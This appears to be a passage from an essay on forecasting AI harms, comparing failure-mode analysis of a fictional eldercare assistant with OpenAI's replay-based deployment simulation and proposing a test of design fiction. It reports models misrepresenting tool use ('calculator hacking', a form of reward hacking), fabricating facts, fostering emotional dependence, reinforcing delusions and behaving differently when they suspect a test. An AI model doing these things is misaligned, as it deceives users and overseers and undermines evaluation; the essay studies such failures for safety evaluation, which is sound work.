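For the two hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 possible failures. Together the teams had found about 83, leaving about 64 unidentified. The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every failure is equally easy to think of. Real groups tend to find the same obvious failures and miss the same ones, such as omitted doses, so the true number is probably higher. Some of these failures will never happen, since the formula estimates how many people could imagine.

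The usability scores don't apply as well to AI products. A test with ten users and eight tasks can confirm that a button is hard to find, but it would almost certainly miss harms that are rare or take months to develop. A small test would therefore make far more correct predictions look like false alarms for a chatbot than for a website.

Website users also choose from a limited number of pages and buttons, so researchers can design a task to check each prediction. Chatbot users can type anything, and they invent new uses after release, so no list of tasks can cover every use. A forecast that is accurate for the listed tasks may be useless for other uses.

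Parts of an AI product do have fixed steps, though, and FMEA suits these. Bramble listens to Irena, summarises the day, writes a note and sends it to Marek, who reads it and decides whether to phone. A team that drew these steps would have to ask how the summary could fail. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* adapts FMEA for machine-learning systems and lists questions to ask about each part, including how it could fail to do its job, what has gone wrong with it before and how people could misuse it. The question about past failures might have reminded the hospital teams of omitted doses.

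FMEA results also go out of date. Shebl and colleagues advise hospitals to repeat the analysis regularly because guidelines and technology change. A company that updates its chatbot every few months would have to repeat it much more often. At 140 hours per analysis, reviewing five major updates a year would take 700 hours of staff time, so the company would probably have to limit most reviews to the steps that had changed. It could then easily miss a change in the chatbot's manner, which can affect every conversation without altering any step on the diagram.

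## Predicting failures by replaying real conversations

A company can check whether an update has made a chatbot colder or more flattering by having the new version answer messages that people have already sent to the old one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. A diagram of the chatbot's steps would not show such changes. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how well the method's forecasts had matched the behaviour of several ChatGPT models after release. Unlike usage studies, which count what people and chatbots have already done, this method produces numerical forecasts that can turn out to be wrong.

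### Five steps

1. Staff draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after a message from the user and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks through these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the company's list.
4. Staff add anything important to the list, then freeze the instructions that another model will use to label each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that get a label is the forecast.
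5. After release, they apply the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user had told GPT-5.2 that his neighbours were sending him messages through the radio. GPT-5.4 would write a new reply, and the grading model would label it if it reinforced the delusion. The forecast rate for this label was 3.1 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 5.2.

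The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the company removed identifying details first. The dataset excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content, encouraging emotional reliance and lying about tools. The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively, but fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results.

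### Direction and size

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Nine of the 20 categories had forecasts from both the simulation and these prompts. In 13 of the 27 cases compared, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the results were closer, with the simulation right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

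The difficult prompts predicted wrongly in six of the 13 cases, and three of those six were about support for extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show which model was worse. They predicted no change each time, while the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000.

To measure how far off a forecast was, Williams and colleagues divided the larger rate by the smaller:

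error = max(forecast ÷ real rate, real rate ÷ forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, where error is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low. For example, a forecast of 10 has an error of 2 whether the real rate is 5 or 20. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 100 to 200.

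That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and about 0.87 for predictions that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

### Assuming that nothing changes

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, that every rate stays where it was for the previous model. Overall, it didn't. They gave each forecast a penalty based on how surprising the real count would have been if the forecast had been correct:

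penalty = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of real replies checked and *K* is the number that got the label. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. A few categories show how uneven it was:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
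|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common categories have the most influence on the average. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast, but nobody should drop a category after seeing the results. A similar problem affects a more favorable result in the paper. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and picking them afterwards guarantees that the no-change forecast is off by at least a factor of 1.5.

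The forecasting error on emotional reliance is the most worrying for a consumer product, given the lawsuits against OpenAI. This label covers replies that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity. The forecast rate was about the same as before, but the real rate was two and a half times as high.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it has searched the web. For example, if a user asks how crowded a town is, the model might use the tool only to divide a population by an area, both from memory, and answer as if it had looked the figures up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers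 wanted.

A workshop could easily have come up with an assistant that pretends to have checked something, but it's hard to imagine anyone writing a story about this particular trick. The researchers say the automated search in step three would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in these releases. However, they ran this check after they knew about the trick, and the trick was fairly common, so they regard the result as encouraging but limited evidence that the search would find other new problems.

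GPT-5.4 then did it 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted, and GPT-5.2's old rate would have been a better guess. To find out why, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Any gap between the resulting rates and the real ones had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this.

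### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers made most of their forecasts before seeing the results, but they did not make all of them before release. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026 and describe them as made before release, although the model's system card is dated 5 March. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

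The researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After the corrections, the simulation forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories, down from eight. The paper gives the results from every stage, so readers can see how much the corrections mattered.

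The same grading model labelled the replies before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable but not necessarily correct. If the model misses half of the replies that encourage dependence, both rates will be half their true values and the forecast will still look accurate.

It has also been hard to keep checking old forecasts. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 from the new model. But the company couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. It could have kept a copy of the old simulation for this purpose.

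### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they typed.

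Newer models wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, and the correlation with real rates was 0.65. Even though the conversations were two or three years old, replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

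GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replays at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original conversations didn't do it. But WildChat did much worse on the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, which include calculator hacking, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the sample contains little of the long, personal talk in which dependence might develop.

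The sample size limits what outsiders can find. By the 3/*n* rule, a kind of misbehaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. Outsiders also can't carry out the fifth step, since only the company has the real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll could check their forecasts because they work at OpenAI.

### Replay and scenarios

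| | Replay | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Many conversations with a similar, earlier product | A description of the product |
| Frequency | A rate for each kind of misbehaviour | None |
| Period covered | One reply | Anything from a moment to several years |
| Evidence of harm | None, only what the model wrote | None, only what someone imagines would follow |
| Rare events | Misses most of them | Can include any that someone thinks of |

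Bramble's makers couldn't use replay before launch, because nobody would have talked to Bramble yet. WildChat wouldn't help much, since its users weren't living with a speaker that reported to their children. A year after launch, the makers could take days of real conversation from users who had agreed, have a new version write the evening notes, and count how many notes left out a fall. They still wouldn't learn whether anyone lay injured overnight or whether Marek had stopped phoning.

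Although this method looks at only one reply at a time, the conversation before that reply can be long, and Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns. But the old model wrote the earlier replies, and the user was responding to those, so the recorded conversations can't show a new model gradually drawing someone into a delusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for this, in which a model plays a difficult user in long conversations about mental health. Those tests can reveal a failure but can't show how often ordinary users will encounter it.

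OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and presents it as an addition to red teaming. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Design fiction can cover a failure that rare if a writer thinks of it.

Models are also less likely to recognize replayed conversations as tests than invented ones, such as the 60 that the Bramble team wrote. This matters because models can often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labeled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests. This advantage may be shrinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that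 model showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so some of the difference may be due to the model rather than the replay.

Design fiction could complement replay, which can only count misbehaviour that someone has described or that the automated search happens to find. Sycophancy, the fault in the April 2025 update, isn't one of the 20 categories. Researchers could turn the story about the man who plans to stop taking his medication into a label, then use replay to measure how often a new model praises plans like his.

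The study compared two ways of using past data, since the difficult prompts also came from real conversations. It didn't test written scenarios, so it doesn't show that replay predicts better than design fiction. The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage in forecasting rates. They were chosen to cause failures, so the researchers had to estimate real-world rates from the failure rates on these prompts, using a line fitted to just three earlier models for each category. For non-violent crime, this produced a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4.

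### A fair test of design fiction

The same five steps would work for stories with a few changes:

| Step | Replay | Test of design fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample past conversations | Pick products at random from those announced but not yet released |
| 2 | Generate the new model's replies | Hold a workshop on each product and write the stories |
| 3 | Search for new misbehaviour | Turn the stories into a harm register |
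| 4 | Freeze the labels and forecasts | Put the register, the comparison lists and the matching rules in a public archive that records the date |
| 5 | Compare with real conversations | Have judges match the entries to recorded harms without knowing which list each came from |

One comparison list should be an older, generic list of AI harms of the same length. Another should contain the harms already on record for similar products, which amounts to assuming that nothing changes. The simulation predicted failures better than the difficult prompts did but not better than that assumption, and the same could easily be true of design fiction. A third list could come from people who discuss the product for as long as the workshop lasts, but without any stories. If they did equally well, the workshop's results would be due to the discussion rather than the fiction.

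The matching rules have to specify which records count, how long the scorers will wait, and how they will group incidents into distinct harms. People who haven't seen any of the lists should do the grouping. The rules also need examples of borderline cases. If Bramble's register lists a cheerful note after a fall and the real case is a cheerful note after a stroke, the prediction might count as a match for the mechanism but not for the kind of harm. The judges could practise on an older product to find out where they disagree before the results matter.

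Hiding where entries came from will be difficult, because entries from stories tend to be specific and generic ones tend to be vague. An editor can remove names and give every entry the same form, with a trigger, a failure and a victim, but must not invent a trigger for a generic entry that has none. At the end, the judges should guess the source of each entry. Williams and colleagues used a similar check on their simulated coding tasks, asking a model to pick the real one from each pair. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, very close to what guessing would produce. If the judges in the design fiction test can identify the source of most entries, readers should discount the result.

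Suppose the register and the generic list for one product have 20 entries each, and two years later there are 12 distinct harms on record. Each match pairs one entry with one harm:

| | Matches on kind | Coverage | Precision | Matches on mechanism | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design fiction | 5 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Generic list | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

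Here the generic list is slightly better at naming kinds of harm, and the stories are better at explaining how those harms happen. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which comparison was the main one. Otherwise they could choose whichever favoured their method.

Testing one product isn't enough to show which list is better. If the two lists were equally good, each would win about half the time, ignoring ties. With 20 products, the stories would have to win on at least 15 to pass the usual 5% threshold, since 14 or more wins would happen by chance almost 6% of the time. Running 20 workshops and waiting two years would be expensive, but much less work than labelling 1.3 million conversations by hand.

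The researchers will probably need to change something during the study, as OpenAI's researchers did. They should date each change, keep the earlier version and report the results for both. They should also test their scoring on made-up data before the real results arrive, which might catch a mistake like the wrong rate for fabricated facts.

The test could also cover frequency if a company agreed to share counts from its logs. Workshop participants would estimate a rate for each entry, and the researchers would measure the error the same way as for replay. If Bramble's participants expected 50 false reassurances per 100,000 notes and the logs showed 400, they would be off by a factor of 8. That is much worse than the simulation's median error of 1.5, but better than its error for calculator hacking.
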